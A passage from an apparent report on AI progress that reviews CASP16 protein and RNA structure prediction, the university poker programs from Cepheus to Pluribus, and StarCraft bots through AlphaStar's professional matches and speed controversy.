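CASP16 had 42 targets involving RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that can fold into complicated shapes. When no similar structure was available as a template, almost all predictions were poor, and the best deep learning entries did no better than traditional methods. Predictions usually got the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks right, but missed most of the unusual ones that help hold the molecule in shape. In one example, the closest prediction had none of the six unusual pairs in the real structure and included one that did not exist.

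Results were better for ligands, small molecules such as drugs that bind to a protein. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a control, beat every participating group, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that chemists would want an error below 1 ångström, and roughly half of the predictions met that standard. But these cases were easy, because the drug companies that supplied most of the data were refining compounds for well-known proteins, and the public archive already held similar structures. The same researchers cite a study in which accuracy fell sharply for unfamiliar complexes.

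CASP16 also asked how strongly each ligand binds. The best entry had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the measurements. Ignoring ties, this means it put about 71% of pairs of ligands in the right order:

(1 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.71

Guessing would get 50%. When the organisers gave entrants the measured structures and let them try again, the results did not improve.

Many proteins also switch between several shapes as they work. Of ten targets with more than one distinct shape, the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate. In a separate test, groups had to describe how a flexible link between two parts of a protein moves. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of laboratory data.

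### How much scarce data explains

Lack of data is the obvious explanation for these weaker results. Single proteins have more measured structures than any other category. In 2024 the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this shortage is the most likely reason that deep learning lags on RNA. AlphaFold 3 makes the comparison more informative because it handles proteins, RNA and ligands in one program. The same lab, using much the same method, did very well on single proteins and poorly on RNA, so the difference probably lies in the data or in the molecules themselves.

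AlQuraishi had anticipated much of this in 2020. He expected DeepMind to have more trouble with small molecules than with complexes, because chemists can make an enormous variety of small molecules, companies keep much of the data private, and the public data is not representative. He thought the folding process would be harder still to predict, because there is almost no experimental data to test predictions against.

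Still, the number of structures cannot be the whole explanation. Predictions of complexes improved greatly with perhaps a tenth of the data available for single proteins. The surfaces where two chains meet resemble those between two parts of one chain, so the network could reuse much of what it had already learned. RNA has less in common with proteins, and its building blocks interact differently, so its structure may be harder to predict however much data there is. Antibodies lack the evolutionary signal, and more structures would not supply it, although a network might learn to do without it. In the test of binding strength, entrants failed even when they had the correct structure.

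OpenBind, a British project, should provide a better test, as it aims to measure 500,000 protein-ligand complexes within five years. Meanwhile, in February 2026, DeepMind's drug discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs announced that its new system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark of unfamiliar protein and ligand combinations. The announcement came too early for OpenBind to have made much difference, so better methods or other data must have helped.

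Kryshtafovych and colleagues list self-distillation, which DeepMind used for proteins, among the promising options for RNA, but they warn of obvious risks. If most of the first network's predictions are wrong, a second network trained on them may learn the same mistakes.

CASP17 focused on these weak areas. The organisers wanted breakthroughs where deep learning "has yet to deliver", and made antibody and other immune complexes a separate category. CASP lists 269 registered groups. The first results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first for single proteins, for complexes overall and for immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a very large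 supercomputer, uses extra evolutionary information, and selects the best of the resulting structures. These rankings do not show whether accuracy on immune complexes has risen much since CASP16.

### Whether the problem is "solved"

Moult's verdict in 2020 was cautious: "In some sense the problem is solved." Much of the argument that followed was about which problem he meant. AlQuraishi separated five that people often call protein folding:

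- predicting the shape of one domain
- predicting the shape of a whole chain
- predicting the shape of a complex
- predicting the main shapes that a protein switches between
- predicting the process by which it folds

He thought AlphaFold 2 had solved a version of the second. For ordinary single chains with known relatives, it could predict the shape to within 3 or 4 ångströms more than 90% of the time.

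Even this narrower claim met reasonable objections. AlphaFold 2 needs related sequences, not just the protein's own, to work out its shape. Its errors are often too large for designing drugs, which may require accuracy well below one ångström. It also learned mainly from crystallized proteins, whose shapes may differ somewhat in a living cell. AlQuraishi accepted these limits but thought the word "solution" would be useless if it had to cover every special case.

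AlQuraishi based his own use of "solved" on a distinction between science and engineering. A problem is scientific while nobody knows whether a route to the answer exists or how long it will take to find, and it becomes engineering once experts know what they have to do, even if the work takes a huge effort. He argued that AlphaFold 2 had turned the first three problems, and possibly the fourth, into engineering, but that the folding process was still a scientific problem.

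This division has held up fairly well. Predictions of complexes improved quickly once people adapted AlphaFold 2 to them. At CASP16, methods still mostly couldn't predict how proteins switch between shapes, the problem he had been unsure about. His claim about complexes looks weakest for antibodies, where it is less clear that anybody knew what to do.

CASP16 also turned up failures on single proteins. Yuan and colleagues describe one target that was a shortened piece of a virus protein. In the measured structure, one end folds back and joins a sheet at the other end. Most programs predicted that this end would stick out as a helix, much as it probably does in the full-length protein. The assessors suspect that the programs are insensitive to such cuts. If so, they rely partly on recognising a familiar family of proteins, and may go wrong when a small change makes one member fold differently.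 In 2020, AlQuraishi had named small changes in sequence as a key test because they matter for understanding disease.

For ordinary proteins, though, there is now little disagreement. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) calls the prediction of single proteins largely solved, with barely any room for improvement in the backbone. In the summer of 2026, DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) links the decision to the company's focus on Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. According to *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph), AlphaFold had largely done what DeepMind built it to do, and outside researchers were already continuing the work. In May, for example, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*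 (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) had reported on ESMFold2, an AI tool behind a new open atlas that greatly increased the number of proteins with a predicted structure.

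## Poker: wins over professionals by university programs, 2015 to 2019

The largest gains in poker came from universities, whereas those in Go and protein structure prediction came after DeepMind put a team on each problem. Research groups at the University of Alberta and Carnegie Mellon University built the first programs to beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker, after ten years of annual competitions. A large lab was involved only in 2019.

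These programs played Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot. Most research was on the two-player, or heads-up, game. In its limit version, all bets have a fixed size, and a player can face about 3 × 10¹⁴ different decisions. In the no-limit version, a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips, which raises the number above 10¹⁶⁰, roughly the scale of Go.

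Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is a bet one player must make before the deal. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

### Hidden cards and equilibrium strategies

A Go program can judge a position without knowing how the players reached it, but a poker program cannot, because the right move in poker depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards.

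Brown and Sandholm (2017), of Carnegie Mellon, illustrate this with a coin game. Only player 1 sees how a coin landed. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it is heads and costs $0.50 if it is tails, or play on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 will sell heads, play on with tails, and make money. Player 2 does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. Playing on is then worth 0.75 − 0.25 = $0.50 to player 1 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling in each case, so player 1 makes nothing on average.

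Swapping the two sale prices leaves the guessing part of the game unchanged, but player 2 should now guess heads three-quarters of the time. To guess well, player 2 therefore has to know the sale prices, even though no sale took place.

These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player using an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, provided the players take turns in each seat. Equilibrium strategies usually involve chance, such as choosing each option at random a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors or sometimes bluffing in poker.

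Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from this ideal. It is how much worse the strategy would do, on average, against the opponent best adapted to it than an equilibrium strategy would do against its own best-adapted opponent. Match results can hide exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy but loses every round to someone who notices. Similarly, the Go program KataGo beat everyone who played normally but lost to opponents trained to find its mistakes.

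### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Nearly all strong poker programs since 2007 have used some form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR extends a simpler procedure called regret matching, which Neller and Lanctot teach with rock-paper-scissors.

After each round, the program works out what every option would have earned against the opponent's actual move and subtracts what it did earn. The difference is its regret for not having chosen that option. It adds up these regrets over time and plays each option with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring totals of zero or less. If no total is positive, it chooses evenly. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, four rounds might go like this (each set of three numbers is for rock, paper and scissors, in that order):

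| Round | Probabilities | Program plays | Opponent plays | Regrets from this round | Total regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Paper | Rock | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |

The program lost round 1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. By round 4 the program plays paper every time, which anyone who expects it can beat. But the program's final answer is the average of the strategies it used in all the rounds. Nebel and Mattmüller explain in *Game Theory* that these averages approach equilibrium if both players use regret matching.

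Poker takes many decisions in a row, so CFR keeps separate regrets for each one. It treats situations that look the same to the player, because they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards, as a single decision. A common version repeats these steps:

1. Play out a hand using both players' current strategies, which start out random.
2. Go back over one player's decisions and calculate what each alternative would have earned, including the further decisions that would have followed.
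3. Add the differences to the regrets, and make actions with higher totals more likely.
4. Do the same for the other player in the next hand.

"Counterfactual" refers to the second step. CFR made much larger games solvable because its memory use grows linearly with the number of decisions, whereas efficient versions of the earlier method needed memory proportional to the square of that number.

### The annual competition and the solution of limit poker

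The University of Alberta's poker group dates from 1996, according to the university's *Poker-playing AI program first to beat pros at no-limit Texas hold 'em* (2017). The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with heads-up limit hold'em, and dozens of research groups and hobbyists then worked on that game. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) write in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that progress was slow, but "not for lack of effort".

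The University of Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost to professionals at limit poker in 2007. The university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference over 3,990 pairs of hands. Polaris narrowly won a second match in 2008.

The largest poker game that researchers could solve grew from a simplified game with 3.94 million decision points in 2005 to one with 38 billion by 2012. Full limit hold'em has about 14 trillion, counting equivalent situations as one. In January 2015, the University of Alberta announced that its program Cepheus had essentially solved the full game. Cepheus used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets any negative total regret to zero, so an action that did badly early can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. The calculation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days.

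Cepheus has an exploitability of just under 1 mbb. Someone who played perfectly against it for 12 hours a day over 70 years could not be confident of coming out ahead. Bowling and colleagues also used it to test older programs:

| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8 |
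| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 1 | – |

The 2009 program did better than its predecessor against Cepheus, although a well-adapted opponent could have won far more from it. Researchers could not measure this weakness, called exploitability, in a game this large until 2011, so for five years the competition rewarded programs for winning matches without accounting for it.

Was Cepheus a jump? From 2005 to 2012, the largest solvable game grew by about 0.57 powers of ten a year. Cepheus went from 10^10.58 decisions to 10^13.14 in two years:

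(13.14 − 10.58) ÷ 0.57 − 2 ≈ 2.5 years ahead of trend

Whether Cepheus was early or late depends on the curve used to project exploitability. If the decline from 2007 to 2012 had continued in a straight line, exploitability would have reached zero within another year, so Cepheus was late. If exploitability instead halved about every 20 months, Cepheus was almost seven years early. The halving curve is more plausible because the last errors are usually the hardest to remove, but even seven years is less than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate jump.

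### Claudico's defeat

No-limit poker was much too large to solve this way. Programs instead solved an abstraction, a smaller game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. If the smaller game allowed bets of $100 and $200 but not $150, the program treated an opponent's $150 bet as one of the allowed sizes.

Carnegie Mellon's Claudico took more than a million core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour) and grew out of Tartanian7, the winner of the most recent annual competition (Brown and Sandholm, 2015, *Claudico*). In April and May 2015, it played four leading professionals at a Pittsburgh casino. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) calls this the first no-limit contest between people and a computer.

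Claudico lost $732,713 in play money over 80,000 hands, or 91 mbb per hand. Crowe's (2015) *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* reports that three of the professionals finished ahead and Jason Les finished behind. Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game*, though, reported a statistical draw. Both descriptions are fair. If luck mattered as much as in a similar 2017 match, the margin of error would have been 95 to 100 mbb either way, slightly more than Claudico's loss.

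A later test, called local best response, found greater weaknesses in other programs built on abstractions. It uses an attacker that knows the program's probabilities and picks whichever action looks best assuming no more betting will follow. The attacker's winnings give a minimum figure for the program's exploitability. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that each of three programs from recent competitions lost at least 3,302 mbb, more than four times what it would lose by folding every hand.

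Much of the problem came from rounding bets. Moravčík and colleagues also tested a strategy that distinguished every possible hand but included only one bet size besides going all in. The attacker could not beat it using the same bets, but won 2,403 mbb per hand when it used other bet sizes.

### DeepStack

Moravčík and colleagues, from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, built a program called DeepStack. At each turn, it calculated a new strategy for the situation it was in, used it for one action, and discarded it, rather than preparing a complete strategy in advance.

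To keep these strategies consistent, DeepStack carried two lists from one decision to the next. One held the probability that it would have each possible hand, given its own actions so far. The other held the value the opponent could expect with each possible hand, which serves the same purpose as the sale prices in the coin game. Each new strategy had to keep the opponent from getting more than those values. DeepStack did not need to interpret the opponent's bets, so it did not have to round them.

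Solving the rest of the hand from an early round would have taken far too long. DeepStack looked ahead to the end of the betting round and then used a neural network to estimate what every hand was worth to each player. The network learned from 11 million randomly generated situations, which the researchers had solved in advance. Moravčík and colleagues proved that

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of CFR rounds at each decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Four times as many rounds halve the second term. The guarantee does not strictly cover the version that played, because it considered only a few bet sizes for itself in order to act within five seconds on one graphics card.

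In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online for a total of 44,852 hands. The researchers asked each of them to play 3,000 hands, and 11 finished. After a correction for luck, DeepStack won 486 mbb per hand overall and 394 against those 11. It beat ten of the 11 by statistically significant margins, including Phil Laak, who had also played Polaris in 2007.

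### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Libratus, kept the abstraction but relied on it much less. It had three parts:

- a "blueprint", a strategy for an abstraction of the whole game, which was detailed for the first two betting rounds and rough for the last two
- a solver that worked out a finer strategy for the rest of the hand from the third round onwards, and started again with the exact amount whenever the opponent made a bet it had not prepared for
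- a self-improver that looked each night for bet sizes the opponents had used often and the blueprint handled poorly, and calculated responses to up to three of them

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in heads-up no-limit poker. Two of them, Dong Kim and Jason Les, had previously played against Claudico. Libratus won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (147 mbb per hand) and finished ahead of each player.

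The humans shared $200,000, partly according to their results. The rules favoured them because they could discuss strategy, study each day's hands with any software they liked, and see the cards Libratus had folded. They worked together to probe it with unusual bet sizes, but its self-improver used those bets to select which parts of its strategy to improve.

Libratus needed a supercomputer. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that it used about 25 million core hours, 13 million of them for experiments and evaluation. Their longer paper gives 12 million because it excludes the half of the cores that sat idle.

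### Which result was stronger

DeepStack's match ended a month before Libratus's began, and the Alberta team described DeepStack as the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm called Libratus "the first—and so far only" AI to defeat top professionals in the heads-up game. They objected that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists and that nobody had shown it could beat the best earlier programs. Libratus had beaten the 2016 competition winner, their own Baby Tartanian8, by 63 mbb per hand.

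Two of the 11 players who finished against DeepStack lost about 1,000 mbb per hand, more than they would have lost by folding every hand. Only the top three won prizes, so players who fell behind had little reason to be careful. DeepStack's higher win rate therefore does not mean it was the better program.

The objection about earlier programs is weaker. Moravčík and colleagues argued that matches between programs are a poor guide to exploitability. They gave the example of two competition programs that were nearly level against each other, although one was at least 1,300 mbb harder to exploit by the local test. The attacker used in that test had beaten the competition programs heavily, but it lost at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack. The test gives only a minimum for exploitability, though, so a stronger attacker might still have found a weakness. Brown and Sandholm measured the exploitability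 of their methods only in small versions of poker.

DeepStack came first and was better shown to be hard to exploit in the full game, but there is stronger evidence that Libratus could beat the best human players.

### Solving during play

Libratus and DeepStack shared one important advance, which was to recalculate the strategy during the hand. Brown and Sandholm tested what it contributed by playing different versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8:

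| Version of Libratus | Win rate (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, with unlikely actions removed | 18 ± 21 |
| With solving during play, against bet sizes Baby Tartanian8 knew | 59 ± 28 |
| With the full solver used against the professionals | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was no better than the previous champion, despite taking millions of core hours to compute. Most of the improvement came from the solver. In a small version of poker, solving again after each unexpected bet reduced exploitability from 1,465 mbb to 119 mbb.

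Earlier programs had also solved the end of a hand during play, but they assumed that the opponent was following the blueprint. The Gradient's *Libratus* calls this approach "unsafe" because an opponent can change strategy. In one of Brown and Sandholm's small games, the approach raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb.

Safe solving lets the opponent take the amount that the blueprint expects their cards to earn instead of playing the subgame (the rest of the hand). The new strategy has to make playing on no more profitable than taking that amount, whichever cards the opponent holds. In the same small game, this cut exploitability to 10 mbb.

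Researchers had known of safe methods since 2014 but did not use them in practice, because these methods did worse than unsafe ones in matches between programs. The early versions were too cautious because they relied on upper limits for what the opponent could earn and guarded against hands that no sensible opponent would still be playing. Libratus used estimates instead of upper limits and gave less weight to those hands.

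### Pluribus

Both programs played only one opponent at a time. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing, and if each player calculates an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may not form one. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm therefore set aside the theoretical guarantee and aimed to beat strong players in practice.

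Their program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Like Libratus, it started from a blueprint and searched for a better strategy during play, but it looked only a limited distance ahead. Beyond that point, it allowed each player to continue with the blueprint or with one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. A strategy that was too predictable would lose to one of these changes. DeepStack had needed millions of solved examples to judge such positions. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, estimate that limiting the search this way probably cut the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

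Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 on a rented server. Pluribus used 28 cores during play, compared with 1,400 for Libratus, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

In the main experiment, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million. It won 48 mbb per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. In another experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and together they lost 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. These are good win rates, but the evidence is weaker than for Libratus. The main result was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.028), but would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

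Brown had joined Facebook AI Research by then, while keeping a post at Carnegie Mellon. Facebook paid the players, but most of the code came from Sandholm's university laboratory, and Pluribus was trained at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. Brown told Scientific American, in *Humans Fold*, that this was "the final milestone" in poker, and he moved on to other games.

### Whether no-limit poker jumped

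Professionals won 91 mbb per hand from Claudico and lost 147 to Libratus less than two years later, a swing of 238. AI Impacts' method cannot test this apparent jump because it requires at least two earlier data points, and Claudico's match was the only one. Results between programs also suggest a large step. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the 2016 competition by 12 and 24 mbb, and Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63. None of these results gives a yearly rate of progress, so there is no sound way to say how many years early the advance came.

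The method seems to have mattered most. Preparing DeepStack's training examples took about 175 core-years, plus half a year on one graphics processor, which was not much more than Claudico had used. Computing power still helped, especially for Libratus, which ran its solver on 50 supercomputer nodes for each game. But two years later, Pluribus showed that a better search could replace most of that computing power.

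Attention to poker had built up over many years and did not jump when a company arrived. Two university groups independently developed similar solvers and beat professionals within about two months of each other, so the advance would probably have come at nearly the same time if only one of them had been working on it. The neglected method was safe solving. Most groups had spent years refining abstractions, and the competition gave them little reason to switch while early versions of safe solving were still losing matches.

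## StarCraft: AlphaStar, 2017 to 2019

StarCraft is a series of science-fiction strategy games from Blizzard Entertainment. Since 2010, students and hobbyists had entered programs known as bots in contests for the older game, StarCraft: Brood War, but no bot had come close to beating a professional. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at the newer game, StarCraft II.

In the usual two-player game, each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Each player then starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game.

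Like poker, StarCraft hides information. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they must send scouts to find out what the opponent is doing. They don't take turns as poker players do, and the game continues while they think. A game lasts about ten minutes on average but sometimes an hour, so an early mistake may not matter until thousands of actions later.

A StarCraft player also has far more options than a Go player, who has about 250 moves per turn. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, because an action combines what to do, which units should do it, and where. Like rock-paper-scissors, StarCraft has no single best strategy, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post that announced the program.

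### The Brood War contests

Brood War came out in 1998, but outside programmers had no convenient way to connect a bot to it until 2009, when the volunteer project BWAPI provided one. Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* describes the contests that followed. The main one began in 2010 at a conference on AI and digital entertainment. A large team at the University of California, Berkeley, built the first winner, Overmind, which used a fast flying unit to harass its opponents. The team did not enter it the next year because they had found that any of the three races could beat it with an early attack.

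The 2011 results show that a bot could do well mainly because its strategy happened to beat those of the other entrants. Skynet, written by a software engineer, won 26 of 30 games against UAlbertaBot, and UAlbertaBot won 29 of 30 against Aiur, but Aiur won 19 of 30 against Skynet.

By 2015 the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition had 22 entrants, which played 20,788 games over two weeks. ZZZKBot came second. It opened every game with the same all-out early attack and won 88% of its games, because few bots could use their workers to defend. The organisers then matched three of the best bots against Djem5, one of the strongest Protoss players outside Korea, who won all seven games.

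In one of those games, the winning bot, tscmoo, had built its fixed defences at a second base. Djem5 ran past them into the main base and killed the workers, while most bots would have stopped to attack the defences. In another, tscmoo correctly calculated that it would lose a battle and retreated, but its units fled in different directions and became easier to destroy. (The matches were slightly unfair to the bots, which their authors had designed for long tournaments in which they could learn from earlier games.)

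The bots were improving quickly against one another. The top three from 2014 finished seventh, sixth and tenth in 2015. But the bots could beat only weak and some average amateurs, who usually learned to exploit their mistakes after a game or two. The organisers hoped that within a year or two several bots would beat amateurs easily.

Most of this work consisted of hand-written rules, with search or learning for particular tasks. That was still true in 2017, when Justesen and Risi, in *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning*, trained a neural network on recorded games to decide what to build next. With this network, UAlbertaBot clearly beat the game's built-in Terran opponent, but the best hand-written strategies were still stronger.

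### Facebook's entry

Facebook had far more money and computing power than the students and hobbyists. Its researchers built a rule-based Brood War bot called CherryPi and gradually replaced parts of it with machine learning. Facebook's team came second in the 2018 contest, behind a Samsung team whose bot, SAIDA, chose among hand-written strategies according to what the opponent was doing. MIT Technology Review reported that Samsung's researchers were also working on reinforcement learning but did not have it ready in time. A Chinese group came third with a bot it had built in six weeks from existing code.

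The large lab lost to Samsung, itself a large company, rather than to amateurs. But Samsung won with the older method, and the bots in the contest as a whole showed no jump in skill. Dave Churchill, one of the organisers, said that bots could beat some amateurs but were nowhere near the professionals: "We aren't even close." The organisers had said almost the same thing in 2015. Judged by which humans they could beat, Brood War programs had improved little in those three years, even though a large lab had joined the contest.

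### A new game with no record

AlphaStar did not enter this contest because it played StarCraft II. Few people had worked on programs for that game, mainly because they lacked Blizzard's permission. BWAPI reads and changes Brood War's memory while the game runs, much as cheating software does. Blizzard tolerated this for Brood War but told the contest organisers that it did not want anything similar for StarCraft II.

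Blizzard and DeepMind announced a joint project on StarCraft II in November 2016 and released an official research interface to the game the following August. In the paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals and colleagues (2017) used the interface to test standard reinforcement learning methods. The programs reached about the level of a novice on small exercises that each isolated one part of the game, but made no significant progress on the full game.

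AlphaStar beat its first professional 16 months after the interface came out. During those months, a Tencent program called TStarBot defeated all the game's built-in opponents, though experts had designed much of its strategy. This record is too short and too mixed to give a yearly rate of progress, so AI Impacts' formula cannot be used to calculate how many years early AlphaStar came.

Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, treats Brood War and StarCraft II as a single record and finds that programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to professional level. On that view, progress was very fast at the end, since the best Brood War bots were still at amateur level in the year AlphaStar beat professionals. But the games differ, nobody has rated the Brood War bots on AlphaStar's scale, and the date for beginner level is based on private conversations with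 bot programmers.

### How AlphaStar learned

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the final program. AlphaStar's neural network receives a coarse map and a list of up to 512 units, with details such as their position and health. It also retains information from earlier in the game. It builds each action one piece at a time, choosing the type of action, the units that will carry it out, the target, and how long to wait before the next observation. This turns one choice among 10²⁶ actions into several much smaller choices. The program does not use tree search.

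DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's network to imitate human players. Using anonymous recordings of online games released by Blizzard, DeepMind trained the network to predict each action in 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The network sometimes also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, so it learned many styles of play instead of an average of them.

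Training on human games alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of human players online. Vinyals and colleagues write that no earlier StarCraft bot had beaten even high-level casual players. A good part of AlphaStar's lead over earlier bots may therefore have come from access to nearly a million human games in a usable form, which nobody had for StarCraft II before 2017.

AlphaStar then improved through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Starting from random play, as AlphaGo Zero had done, would not have worked. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will lose when it first tries aircraft, and it has almost no chance of finding by luck the thousands of correct actions needed to build aircraft and use them well. DeepMind therefore penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from human play, and in some games rewarded it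 for following a strategy taken from a human recording.

Self-play had another weakness here. A program may learn strategy B because it beats A, then C because it beats B, and then return to A because it beats C, just as the 2011 bots beat one another in a circle. Training against all past versions at once prevents this but wastes many games on opponents that the program already beats. DeepMind instead chose past opponents with a probability proportional to

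(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the program's chance of beating that opponent, and p sets how strongly the choice favours hard ones. Suppose p is 2 and the program beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays 71% of its games against the opponent that usually beats it and only 1% against the one it nearly always beats.

Even this was not enough, because none of the past opponents had been looking for the program's mistakes. DeepMind therefore trained a whole league of players with different jobs:

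- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played themselves in 35% of games, past players in 50%, and in the remaining 15% mostly old opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
- Three main exploiters tried only to beat the main agents. Once they had found a strategy that worked, DeepMind saved a copy as a new opponent and reset them to the imitation stage, so that they would look for another.
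- Six league exploiters searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

The league grew to almost 900 saved players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. The main agents had therefore mostly stopped cycling through strategies that beat one another in turn.

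The researchers also used shorter training runs, on one map with only Protoss players, to measure what each part contributed. On their rating scale, the easiest built-in opponent rated 418 and the hardest they tested rated 603.

| Training method | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
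| With strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, the program was worse than the easiest built-in opponent. Reinforcement learning that only started from imitation added 84 points, and most of the later improvement came from keeping the program close to human strategies while it trained. The exploiters added 284 points. Longer training might have narrowed some of these gaps, but human games mattered much more in StarCraft than in Go, where AlphaGo Zero did better without them.

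### Ten wins and a loss

On 12 December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO, 5–0. TLO normally played Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. A week later, after more training, the program beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0. DeepMind described MaNa as one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019 and broadcast a new game, which MaNa won. This time AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as people do, and it had trained for only seven days. MaNa found a way to make it mishandle its army and used it again. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that TLO and MaNa faced 11 different versions of AlphaStar in their 11 games. So, unlike Djem5, they could not study one opponent over several games.

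Many players thought the December matches were unfair. AlphaStar had seen everything within its units' sight at once, without using a camera, and seemed to act with inhuman speed. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional.

Korzekwa checked the recordings and found that averages were misleading. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute over five seconds, and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early, while switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, whereas AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when nearly every action had a purpose.

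In 15 other games between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of anyone exceeding 400 to 450 useful actions per minute in combat. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its wins over MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won the matches because of its speed, but he acknowledged that his method relied on his own judgment of which actions counted as combat.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. It cited the camera version's score on an internal leaderboard, which was over 7,000 points and almost as high as the original's. But that leaderboard was based on games between AlphaStar's own versions, and MaNa beat the camera version in their first game. As with AlphaGo, ratings from games between versions of the same program probably exaggerated AlphaStar's strength against people.

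### The Grandmaster rating

DeepMind then rebuilt AlphaStar under stricter rules developed with Blizzard and professional players. The new version had to use the in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It also reacted with a delay, and its peak speeds were well below those of its human opponents. In recordings from players who believed they had faced it online, Korzekwa found peaks of about 380 actions per minute, none of them in combat.

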